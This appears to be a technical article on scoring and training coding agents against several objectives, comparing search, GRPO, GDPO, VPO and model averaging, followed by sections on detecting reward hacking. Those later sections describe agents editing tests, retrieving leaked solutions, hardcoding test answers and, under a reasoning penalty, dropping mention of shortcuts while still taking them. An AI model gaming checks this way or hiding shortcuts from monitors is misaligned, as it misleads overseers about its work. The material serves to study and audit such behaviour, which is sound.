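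VERAS adds two kinds of checks. Programs called observers recalculate specific constraints from the task's data and report each violation, the records involved and, where possible, its size. A separate language-model agent, the challenger, reads the task and the solution in a fresh context and looks for violations that the observers don't cover. The search then follows a fixed order:

1. **Restore.** If the output is malformed or violates a constraint, the coding agent receives the details and repairs it.
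2. **Audit.** If the solution looks valid but the observers don't cover every requirement, the challenger examines it.
3. **Improve.** If time remains, the coding agent tries to lower the cost or improve whatever else the task optimizes.

A revision replaces the current solution only if its output format and checked violations are no worse. During the improvement stage, it must also have no detected violations. The rule doesn't require a better objective value, so a valid schedule can replace one that
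 scores better on the objective. A team that can calculate the objective from the schedule should probably compare objective values too.

The agent receives the task description and data but not the benchmark's evaluator or reference solutions. Tasks with several stages are a partial exception, because the benchmark reveals the next stage only after the previous one has passed its evaluation.

VERAS passed 46 of the 107 tasks in ORAgentBench (43.0%), compared with a published result of 38 (35.5%) for Codex, an ordinary coding agent, using the same model. Five of the eight extra passes were on the 34 hardest tasks. But the difference could be due to chance, and Ma and colleagues didn't rerun Codex or give both systems the same amount of computation. They had also inspected failures on this benchmark while developing VERAS, so they describe the result as performance on a development benchmark.

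Ma and colleagues tested the separate parts of VERAS on six hard tasks. The full system passed five. It passed none without the challenger, three without the observers, and two when either the restore stage or the acceptance rule was removed. These differences probably overstate the value of each part, because each reduced version got a new run while the full system kept its original result. That result was unusually good, since VERAS passed only 12 of the 34 hard tasks overall, and the full system might also have done worse on a second run.

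One of their industrial studies shows how much runs can vary. The task was to place 625,191 computing jobs in two data centers while keeping the peak traffic between them low. One VERAS run got the peak down to 1,111 Gbps, compared with 1,239 for Codex, but another got it down only to 1,567.

The observers also limit what the search can correct. If they report no violations, the solution satisfies the constraints they check, but the challenger may still miss violations of other constraints. Even with both the observers and the challenger, half of the hard tasks ended without a valid solution.

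## Training a model on several scores

Search improves the output for one task without changing the model. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that a single attempt at a new task is more likely to be good. With search, an engineer can correct a bad rule for combining scores by reranking the same candidates in seconds, but correcting it after training usually requires training the model again.

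### From rewards to updates

GRPO reinforces outputs that score above their group's average. As *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) sets out, an output with reward r_i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (s + δ),

where r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training reinforces the output, or discourages it if the advantage is negative. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so the update can't separate the edit that sped up a program from a useless comment next to it.

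If the five search-endpoint patches were a group, and the reward were the weighted sum from the section on combining scores, the advantages would be:

| Patch | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | −0.64 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| D | 0.46 | −1.10 |
| E | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Training would push the model towards patches C and B, despite their failed tests and security flaw, and away from A and D, which have no known faults.

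Dividing by s has two side effects. The first is that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this for pass/fail rewards. If the model succeeds at a prompt with probability p, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, gives every improvement the same weight.

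The other side effect matters more when there are several scores, because a score with a small weight can still have a large influence on training. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct, and the engineer has added a brevity bonus of at most 0.01. Only the bonus then varies, so s is tiny, and dividing by it scales the bonus up to the size of an ordinary reward. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that the bonus's weight almost cancels out in such groups, though not in groups where the main score also varies.

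Agents that take many steps can make this worse. In a group of four outputs, no advantage can exceed 1.5. The training software in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) instead pooled up to 200 individual steps, which raises the limit to about 14. In that setup, a small added reward produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction.

### Normalizing each score separately

The usual way to train on several scores is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can hide how much better one output is than another. Suppose there are two outputs and two pass/fail scores. If the first output fails both, the totals are (0, 1) when the second passes one and (0, 2) when it passes both. GRPO turns both cases into (−0.71, 0.71), so the second output gets no more credit for passing both than for passing one.

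Their method, GDPO, normalizes each score k within the group before adding:

A_k,i = (r_k,i − r̄_k) / s_k

A_i = w_1 · A_1,i + … + w_n · A_n,i.

It then subtracts the average of A over the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger. Without this last step, training sometimes failed.

| Totals | Second output's result | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
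|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Wins one score, ties the other | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 2) | Wins both | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| (1, 1) | Wins one, loses one | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Liu and colleagues also give an example with three outputs, where the first score is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so the model learns nothing from these outputs under GRPO. They state that GDPO produces non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the advantages are zero, because the normalized scores, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel exactly.

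Within one group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, except that it divides each score's weight by that score's spread in the group. This helps when the important score is the rare one, because a single correct program among eight then counts for a lot. It does harm when the rare success is on a minor score. Suppose four of eight programs are correct but slow, one is wrong but fast, and three are wrong and slow. With equal weights:

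| Program | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and slow | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Wrong and fast | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| Wrong and slow | −1.21 | −1.29 |

GDPO reinforces the fast wrong program more than twice as strongly as a correct one. It ranks the wrong program first whenever speed has more than about two-thirds of the weight of correctness. A plain weighted sum would rank the correct programs first whenever speed has less weight than correctness. Counting speed only for correct programs solves the problem, since no program in this group would then earn a speed point.

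Noisy measurements are another risk. If eight programs are equally fast and their measured times differ only through timing error, GDPO scales that error up as if it were a real difference in speed. If the scores were added before normalizing, the error would be small next to the differences in correctness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread makes GRPO's updates noisier.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and code. In mathematics, an answer earned the second score if it was at most 4,000 tokens long.

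| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, length counts only if correct | Accuracy | 55.4% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
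| TACO programs, two scores | Tests passed | 28.1% | 45.1% | 48.4% |
| TACO programs, three scores | Tests passed | 28.1% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The tool-calling figures are averages of five training runs, so they are the best evidence here. Dropping the division by s didn't work on the same task. The 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.3%, and it never learned the required format.

The AIME rows say as much about the reward as about the method. With a plain length score, both methods made the model less accurate than it had been before training. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, and the model learned brevity first. Halving the weight of the length score changed the share of long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 points. Gating it on correctness changed the result much more, and only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model. (AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a few points there amount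 to about one problem.)

Other groups have found smaller gains or none. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a coding model on seven scores. GDPO's average over four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Their own method keeps the sum but divides it by a measure of how strongly the scores correlate, which changes how much each group counts relative to others but not the direction of the update within a group. This method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

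*What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four GDPO runs, none of which beat a baseline that counted extra scores only for correct outputs. This is weak evidence against GDPO because at least two of the runs crashed or ran out of memory, but the recommendation to gate extra scores on correctness agrees with the AIME result. By contrast, *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate normalization beat GRPO for image captions scored on accuracy, coverage and fluency.

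Changing the normalization can't fix a summed reward that favors the wrong behavior. Hu and colleagues also trained agents with one point for completing the user's task and one for resisting an attack hidden in the data the agent reads. An agent that does nothing earns the second point. After GRPO training, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 90% of attack-free tasks in the training environment, up from 38%, but its completion rate on a different benchmark fell from 65% to 30%. With Hu and colleagues' own method, that rate fell only to 60%, but the reward still gives an agent that does nothing as much as one that completes the task and falls for the attack.

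GDPO also gives one advantage to a whole output. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) notes that when an agent works over many turns, a single advantage can't identify which turn helped.

### Rewarding a set of answers

GRPO tends to make a model's outputs more alike, because it reinforces whichever kind of output currently scores highest. That suits a team that will use one attempt, but a team that generates 30 candidates and picks one gains little from the extra candidates if all 30 are nearly the same.

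Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train for this case. The method, VPO, has the model write three answers in one output, so it can see its earlier answers while writing the next. The reward for the set S is

R(S) = average over random weights **w** of the highest **w** · **r**(y) among the answers y in S,

where **r**(y) is an answer's reward vector. In practice VPO draws 100 random weightings for each prompt, finds the best answer in the set under each, and averages those results. GRPO then compares whole sets with each other.

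With two scores, three copies of an answer that scores (0.8, 0.8) receive a VPO reward of 0.80. Replacing two of the copies with answers that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises the reward to 0.84, although either of those answers would average only 0.5 by itself. Like any weighted sum, VPO's reward gives no credit for unsupported trade-offs, which are Pareto-optimal answers that no weighting ranks first.

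They tested it on four tasks. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the five scores cover the paragraphs cited and the final answer. In Maze, the model plans a route that should reach the exit, collect gold and diamonds, and avoid lava, but no route can do all of these. In EUREQA, the model must identify a chain of five hidden entities, and ToolRL tests tool calls. The table shows the best combined score among 30 candidates. Max@k, an earlier method, trains for the best of several independent answers under one fixed score.

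| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |

On MuSiQue, a pool of 30 answers from the GRPO model contained on average 1.3 that differed in their scores. VPO's pools contained 3.3, and 2.4 of those earned at least half the possible score. Max@k achieved most of VPO's gain over GRPO, and on ToolRL it matched VPO.

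Maze is a warning about training at all. After GRPO training, the model found essentially the same route every time, so its best of 30 was no better than its best of 3. VPO did better, but the untrained model did better still:

| Candidates | Untrained | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.341 | 0.432 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.432 | 0.591 |
| 30 | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.593 |

A team that could afford ten or more attempts per maze would have done at least as well without any training.

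VPO does worse than GRPO when there is only one attempt. In a separate pair of MuSiQue runs, a single answer from the VPO model scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.74 for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO also solved more problems with one program each, but VPO overtook it as the number of programs grew. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search with each model on 32 problems that neither had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model kept finding new solutions over 200 rounds, while the GRPO model stopped improving early.

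VPO's lead over GRPO could come from extra feedback rather than variety, since VPO scores three answers per output and so gets more feedback from the same number of outputs. But when GRPO got three times as many outputs, its best-of-3 score on MuSiQue rose from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779. Normalizing each score separately, as GDPO does, didn't explain the lead either. GDPO scored about the same as GRPO, with 0.737 at the normal number of outputs and 0.765 at three times as many. With more random sampling, VPO's lead stayed at about 0.08 on MuSiQue but fell from 0.034 to 0.014 on EUREQA. Each method had one training run per task, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

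The benefit also depends on the scores ranking answers differently. On UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, a scoring model rated answers on five qualities, including honesty and helpfulness, and the ratings rose and fell almost together. VPO showed no advantage there, with a best-of-50 score of 0.776 against GRPO's 0.779.

### Where these experiments used answer keys

Most of the scores in these experiments wouldn't exist for a new task.

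| Experiment | Scores that need a solved task | Scores available at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO, tool calling | Match with stored calls | Format |
| GDPO, mathematics | Match with the known answer | Length |
| GDPO, code | Share of the benchmark's tests passed | Whether the program runs without errors |
| *CorrGRPO*, code | Tests; speed and structure compared with a reference program | Format, syntax, compilation |
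| VPO, MuSiQue | Correct paragraphs, correct answer | None |
| VPO, LiveCodeBench | The benchmark's tests | None |
| VPO, Maze | None | All four, by replaying the route |

Using answer keys in training is legitimate, but the VPO results also use them to select outputs. "Best of 30" means the best according to the answer key, and the evolutionary search on LiveCodeBench got its feedback from the same tests that determined whether a problem was solved. These figures are therefore upper limits on what a company could get from the same pools of outputs with its own verifier.

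A poor verifier could reverse the comparison. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to a task and is right on 70% of tasks. Another gives varied answers, 60% of which are correct on every task. A team submits the first answer that its verifier accepts. By the odds formula from the section on correctness, the varied model's odds of being right are 1.5 · t/f, so it beats the repetitive model only if t/f is above about 1.56. With the attacker's tests from AdverMCTS, where t/f was about 1.9, the varied model would reach 74%. With a verifier that discriminates no better than the CodeQL scans, where t/f was about 1.1, it would reach 63%, below the repetitive model's 70%.

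Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues didn't run an experiment that picks candidates with an imperfect verifier and then grades the picks with an answer key. These GDPO comparisons also don't show what happens when the main correctness score in training has false positives. Sijwali and Saha trained a model using scores from a deployable security scanner, but every output in their pilot got the full security score, so the pilot doesn't answer the question.

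### Averaging two trained models

With GDPO, a developer has to set the weights before training starts. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer can adjust a trade-off afterwards.

In one experiment, separate copies of a model were trained on programming problems with rewards that differed only in strictness. The loosest version rewarded a program for passing every test with an input shorter than 100 characters. Each stricter version raised that limit tenfold, up to one million characters, and the strictest used all the tests. Correct but slow programs can pass tests with short inputs, so a loose reward accepts them.

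The stricter rewards didn't simply produce better programmers. For a 32-billion-parameter model on the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the averages over three training runs were:

| Tests used in training | Too slow or too much memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

The share of problems solved hardly changed. The strictly trained model presumably attempts cleverer algorithms and gets more of them wrong. Some slow programs may also contain bugs that the time limit hides. Zheng and colleagues therefore reran the slow programs with 100 times as much time and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. Between 5% and 32% were wrong, depending on the setting, but the trade-off remained.

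They then combined the two extreme models by averaging their parameters one by one:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_loose + α · θ_strict.

The averaged model is identical to the loosely trained model at α = 0 and the strictly trained one at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every parameter is halfway between the two. As α rose from 0 to 1, the model gradually failed less often from slowness and more often from wrong answers, following the same curve as the separately trained models. Six training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 67,600 GPU-hours in the simplest setting, so training only the two extremes and averaging them would save about two-thirds of that.

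Values of α outside 0 to 1 continued the trend. The share of problems solved barely changed between −0.5 and 1.5, but beyond that range the models increasingly failed to finish their answers. At α = 2, the model's correct programs were on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on problems that both solved. On those where the strict model's program took more than a second, they were 1.30 times as fast. That figure is probably inflated, because choosing problems where the strict model happened to write slow code favors the other model.

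The averaged models also solved different problems. Across all values of α, every model solved 24% of the hard problems, none solved 28%, and only some solved 47%. Spreading 250 attempts over five of the models raised the chance of at least one correct program by 3.3 points over the best single model. But Zheng and colleagues picked the five using the same problems, and on newer problems the approach helped only with many candidates and submissions. They also filtered candidates with each problem's public tests, which a deployed system could do where such tests exist. After this filtering, the gain on the original problems was about two points for a single submission.

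A smaller experiment applied the idea to the choice between single attempts and search. Averaging a model trained for a single attempt with one trained for the best of eight attempts produced a smooth range of compromises. A team could therefore adjust how varied its model's outputs are after seeing how good its verifier is.

These results come from programming-contest problems, with models that started from the same parameters and differed in one respect. *Rewarded Soups*, an earlier paper that Zheng and colleagues cite, also traced a Pareto front by averaging models trained on different rewards. Zheng and colleagues didn't test security or running cost, so a team that wants to trade those off should check a few values of α on held-out tasks before relying on the method.

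### Choosing between training and search

The choice between search and training depends mainly on how often a pool of candidates contains a correct one and on the size of the selection gap. If the pools rarely contain a correct candidate, search will rarely succeed, but training on old tasks or using a stronger model may help. If the gap is large, the verifier needs to be improved before the team uses it for either search or training. If the team can't improve the verifier but has many solved tasks, training has an advantage over search because it can use the answer keys for those tasks, and the trained model can then produce a single answer to a new task without any selection.

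If the verifier finds the good candidates, search already works, and training mainly reduces its cost. If a team generates eight candidates per task at $0.50 each and pays $0.10 to check each one, a task costs $4.80. If a trained model did as well in one attempt, a task would cost $0.60, and a $50,000 training run would pay for itself after about 11,900 tasks. The team would have to redo this calculation whenever it switched to a new base model.

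Search is also the better choice while priorities are still changing, because a new latency limit or gate applies to every candidate from the next ranking on. A trained preference for fast code stays until someone retrains the model or, if they kept a second model to average with, changes the averaging weight α.

Teams should train a model for the way they will use it. If it will make a single attempt at each task, the evidence favors counting the minor scores only when the output is correct. Normalizing each score separately is also worth testing. If the model will generate many candidates and a reliable verifier will choose among them, VPO or Max@k makes more sense, and teams should compare the trained model with the untrained one using the same number of candidates. In both cases, they should measure the verifier's error rates again after training.

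## Detecting when the scores are being gamed

A wrong output can pass a verifier by accident, or because a search or training run found a way to earn the score without doing the work. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, or gaming. *The Verification Horizon* treats gaming as a special kind of false positive and warns that models find new ways to game verifiers as they improve.

### How a score rises while the work gets worse

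Suppose a model writes eight patches for a hard bug. One fixes it, three use a shortcut that passes the tests without fixing the bug, and four fail. With a pass/fail reward, GRPO reinforces each of the four passing patches equally, so the shortcut gets three times as much total reinforcement as the real fix. If the model later takes the shortcut seven times out of eight and never fixes the bug, its pass rate has risen from 4/8 to 7/8 while its rate of real fixes has fallen from 1/8 to zero.

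Gaming is most likely on hard tasks, where a shortcut may be easier to find than a correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favors gamed outputs over correct ones that earn the same reward. It also cites experiments in which stronger optimization and more capable models widened the gap between the score and what the developers wanted.

Search has the same problem even though the model doesn't change. If 1% of candidates game the verifier and always rank first, search returns one of them about 5% of the time with five candidates and 87% of the time with 200.

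### Whether more objectives help

Suppose another run of the agent on the search endpoint produces patch F, which stores the right results for the searches in the 40 tests and returns nothing for any other search. F passes every test. It also answers in 5 ms, has no scanner findings and cost $0.20 to produce, so the shortcut scores well on the extra objectives too, and F dominates all five other patches.

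Counting speed and cost only for correct patches doesn't help either, since F passes the tests that define "correct". Replaying recent searches from the server logs would expose F immediately.

An added score prevents a shortcut only if taking the shortcut lowers that score. For example, a test gate stops an empty file from winning on security. But every added score is also a new target for gaming. In the GDPO experiments, a model trained with a length score learned to be brief before it learned to be accurate. Before adding a score, a team should work out the easiest way to raise it and whether an existing check would reject the result.

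### Three demands on a verifier

The Qwen Team judges verifiers by three criteria. Scalability is whether a verifier can produce scores cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of what the user wants the scores reflect. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay reliable on unusual or adversarial outputs, and as the model improves. In their assessment, most verifiers meet only two of the three:

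| Verifier | Meets | Falls short on |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Scalability, and robustness to a fair degree | Faithfulness, because they cover little of what users want |
| Language-model judges | Scalability and faithfulness | Robustness, because a stronger model can exploit them |
| Expert review | Faithfulness and robustness | Scalability |

The Qwen Team's work on web pages is an example of the second row. Judges that scored a page from its source code and screenshots could give longer code higher scores, so the models in training wrote more and more code. The team then built a judge that uses the page. One model plans a list of clicks and other actions, a program performs them in a browser, and another model scores the recording along with the code. Training with this judge gave higher test scores, and output length stayed stable.

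*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, calls a verifier robust if a search cannot reach any input that it scores wrongly. By that definition, a verifier could be robust enough for choosing among five candidates but not for a long training run.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep updating the verifier. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem rules out a perfect general checker, but it doesn't show how quickly a particular verifier will fail in training.

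### Monitoring how a coding agent gets its result

The Qwen Team trained coding agents on tasks built from real code changes on GitHub, using tests as the reward. They first had an agent filter out tasks with unreliable rewards. The agent checked whether each description gave enough information to solve the task, and whether the tests matched the description. Some descriptions referred to private chats, and some tests required a typo from the original code. Against human labels, one version of the filter had a precision of 97% on the first check but only 74% on the second.

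Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same. The tasks a model never solved also included many more bad ones than the tasks it usually solved. A success rate of zero may therefore mean that the tests are wrong rather than that the task is hard.

Filtering can't stop an agent from passing good tests by improper means. The Qwen Team found that agents took two broad kinds of shortcut. They used something left open in the environment, such as tests they could edit, or looked for an existing solution elsewhere. After the team removed later code changes from the project histories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it, runs with the first kind of shortcut passed less often than average. Runs that retrieved solution material passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. These are only correlations, and agents may take some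 shortcuts mainly on tasks they are already failing.

To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen Team added a monitor to training. It records each run's commands, network use, edited files and final patch, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduces the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, an agent reviews a sample of runs and adds new recurring shortcuts to the list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. Its third row is calculated from the first two.

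| Share of runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no flagged behavior ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with flagged behavior ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Flagged, whether or not the run passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The ordinary pass rate was 7.7 points higher without the monitor. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that triggered the monitor in more than a third of its runs. Late in that model's training, clean results fell sharply, although the pass rate could still rise.

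The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. "Clean" means only that the monitor found nothing, and training had rewarded the model for avoiding that monitor's flags. A model that learned to disguise its shortcuts would produce similar figures. Human review, or a second monitor not used in training, could show how much of the drop was real. The paper's introduction also attributes these results partly to the task filter, but the comparison varies only the monitor.

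### Measuring how strongly an added score pushes

If a team adds a score and sees no gaming, the score may be robust, or it may have had too little influence for gaming to pay. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, propose a pressure ratio to tell these apart. For a search that maximizes Q + λV, where Q is the main task score, V the added score and λ its weight, the ratio over a run is

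ρ = (average of λ · V) / (standard deviation of Q).

It compares the added score's average contribution with the ordinary variation in the main score. When ρ is far below 1, the added score has little influence on the search. Here is a fictional search with five rounds:

| Round | Q | V | Q + 0.1V | Q + 5V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.703 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.746 | 1.04 |
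| 3 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.782 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.764 | 0.96 |

The average of V is 0.04 and the standard deviation of Q is 0.028. With a weight of 0.1, ρ is 0.004/0.028, or about 0.14, and round 4 wins, just as it would without V. With a weight of 5, ρ is about 7, and round 2 wins even though its main score is 0.04 lower.

The ratio ρ can mislead because it uses the average of V, not its spread. If V were 0.04 in every round, ρ would be the same, but V could never change the order. A team should also count how often removing the added score changes the winner. Lee and colleagues report this count alongside ρ.

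Their own verifier checks an agent's explanation of why it chose the input features, model type and settings for a machine-learning pipeline. If the agent claims that income matters for predicting credit risk, for example, the verifier removes income, retrains the model and records how far accuracy falls. The explanation's score, called fidelity here, is roughly the average fall over all the claims.

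In the configuration that Lee and colleagues had been using, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.089 across six datasets. Removing the added score changed the winner in 5 of 18 runs, and only between pipelines with equal accuracy. The absence of gaming in that configuration was almost no evidence of the verifier's robustness, because the search had barely tested it. This problem was hard to see from the weight in the settings, because a separate rule reduced that weight when accuracy was low. On one dataset, the rule cut the average weight from 0.088 to 0.030.

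Lee and colleagues then raised the weight until ρ reached 64 on one dataset. An agent can game an average by making fewer claims. If only two of eight claims matter, dropping four of the others doubles the score. The agents didn't do this, even at the highest weight. But when a prompt explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, they made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets. During the search, the agents saw their scores but not their number of claims, and had at most 38 rounds to find the shortcut. Lee and colleagues therefore don't treat the absence of gaming as evidence of robustness.

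On a dataset of shop products, the original configuration had lower accuracy with the added score than without it (0.675 compared with 0.794) and lower fidelity (0.056 compared with 0.163). Lee and colleagues call this their most direct evidence that such a score can backfire. The evidence is fairly weak because ρ was only 0.007 on that dataset, the lowest of the six datasets. Chance, or a separate rule that used the verifier to break ties, seems a more likely cause than pressure from the objective.

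### When the agent can query the verifier first

Many agents can consult a verifier before submitting their output, as a coding agent does when it runs the visible tests. Lee and colleagues compared agents with and without a tool that removes a feature and reports the effect on accuracy. Agents with the tool could use it up to four times per round. The table gives each result without the tool, then with it. Lee and colleagues measured fidelity on held-out data after the search.

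| Dataset | Claims per round | Share of tested claims that passed | Held-out fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon | 25.6 → 14.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Credit-G | 12.4 → 11.7 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Ecommerce | 17.6 → 12.6 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Butterfly | 15.5 → 14.3 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.093 → 0.090 |
| Breast Cancer | 10.5 → 10.3 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Electricity | 8.9 → 11.1 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.040 → 0.041 |

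Madelon is an artificial dataset in which 480 of the 500 features are noise. On this dataset, agents made 42% fewer claims with the tool and fidelity halved, but the share of claims that passed hardly changed. A developer who tracked only that share would have missed both declines. The agents may have kept the claims they had seen pass and dropped others that were also informative.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. The study used one language model and three random seeds per condition. On Madelon, the 95% interval for fidelity is 0.005 to 0.274 with the tool, which contains the interval of 0.142 to 0.250 without it. With three runs, these figures imply that one run with the tool scored about 0.27, higher than any run without it, while the other two scored close to zero.

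The scoring rule may explain the two low runs. For pipelines with ten features or fewer, it caps the measured fall in accuracy at 0.02 and removes only one feature when it tests a group of claims together. Two of the three Madelon pipelines designed with the tool were that small, as were all three on Credit-G, but no pipeline designed without the tool was. On Credit-G, the cap is below the lowest score without the tool, so fidelity would have fallen no matter how good the explanations were.

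### Penalizing what a model writes about its shortcuts

Developers can also notice gaming by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, shows written reasoning from a model that was gaming a code-repair task. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

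Google found signs of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce the company's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage about this run from the full safety report. The penalty for shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning, with these results:

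| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms in the reasoning that suggest a shortcut | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that gaming had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left out of the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

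In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop, but the comparison covers only two runs.

Keeping penalties away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained a model with a common penalty that keeps it close to its starting version. The model still learned to game its tasks, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve them.

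The Qwen Team's monitor carries less of this risk because it penalizes actions. To avoid the penalty, a model has to give up the shortcut or disguise it. If the penalty applied to the model's reasoning, the model could stop mentioning the shortcut and still take it, so a team that reads a model's reasoning to detect gaming should leave that reasoning out of the reward.

### An audit procedure

The audit should start before any optimization. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. Whenever an attack succeeded, they added a check and tested it on the attack and the reference solutions, since a check that stops the attack may also reject good work. A company without reference solutions can instead use outputs its engineers have already approved. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also recommends auditing a verifier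 before training on it, and demonstrates two simple attacks, one that uses padding and one that exploits a score that has reached its limit.

A team also needs held-out checks. *No Free Checker* recommends scoring the same outputs twice at each checkpoint, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers that the model has never trained on. Error rates measured before training may no longer hold, so the team has to track the gap between the two scores over time. The held-out checks should also differ in kind from the training verifier, since similar checks tend to miss the same errors. If the team uses a held-out check to choose among versions, that check becomes part of the search, so the team should keep another check unused until the final result.

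Held-out checks make mistakes too, so experts should periodically review a random sample of the outputs that the verifier accepted. If 5% of accepted outputs are gamed, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 20 has a 64% chance. Reviewers can find new shortcuts faster by looking at the highest-scoring outputs and those on which the checks disagree. They should keep those cases separate from the random sample, because only the random sample gives an unbiased error rate. They should also review a few rejected outputs to measure false negatives.

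Here is how such an audit might look for a fictional training run:

| Audit | Passed training tests | Passed held-out tests | Wrong, of 50 accepted outputs | Average patch length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 49% | 3 | 41 lines |
| 2 | 61% | 57% | 3 | 43 lines |
| 3 | 70% | 63% | 4 | 44 lines |
| 4 | 79% | 62% | 10 | 70 lines |
| 5 | 88% | 55% | 19 | 118 lines |

Until the third audit, the model improves on both sets of tests. At the fourth, its training score is 9 points higher but its held-out score has stopped rising. The increase from 4 wrong outputs to 10 could be due to chance on its own, but together with the stalled held-out score and the longer patches, it is reason enough to pause. By the fifth audit, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct has fallen from about 64% to 55%.

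The last column shows why logs should include quantities that nobody rewards. Patch length, the number of claims or the number of edited test files may reveal a shortcut before any score does. The team should also log each objective separately, with the weight actually applied to it, because a total can rise when speed improves slightly more than correctness falls.

To find out what each score contributes, the team can remove one at a time. For a finished pool of candidates, this only takes a new ranking. In the search-endpoint example, with gates on tests and scanner findings followed by the weighted sum, the results for patches A to E are:

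| Score removed | Winner |
|---|---|
| None | E |
| Tests | C |
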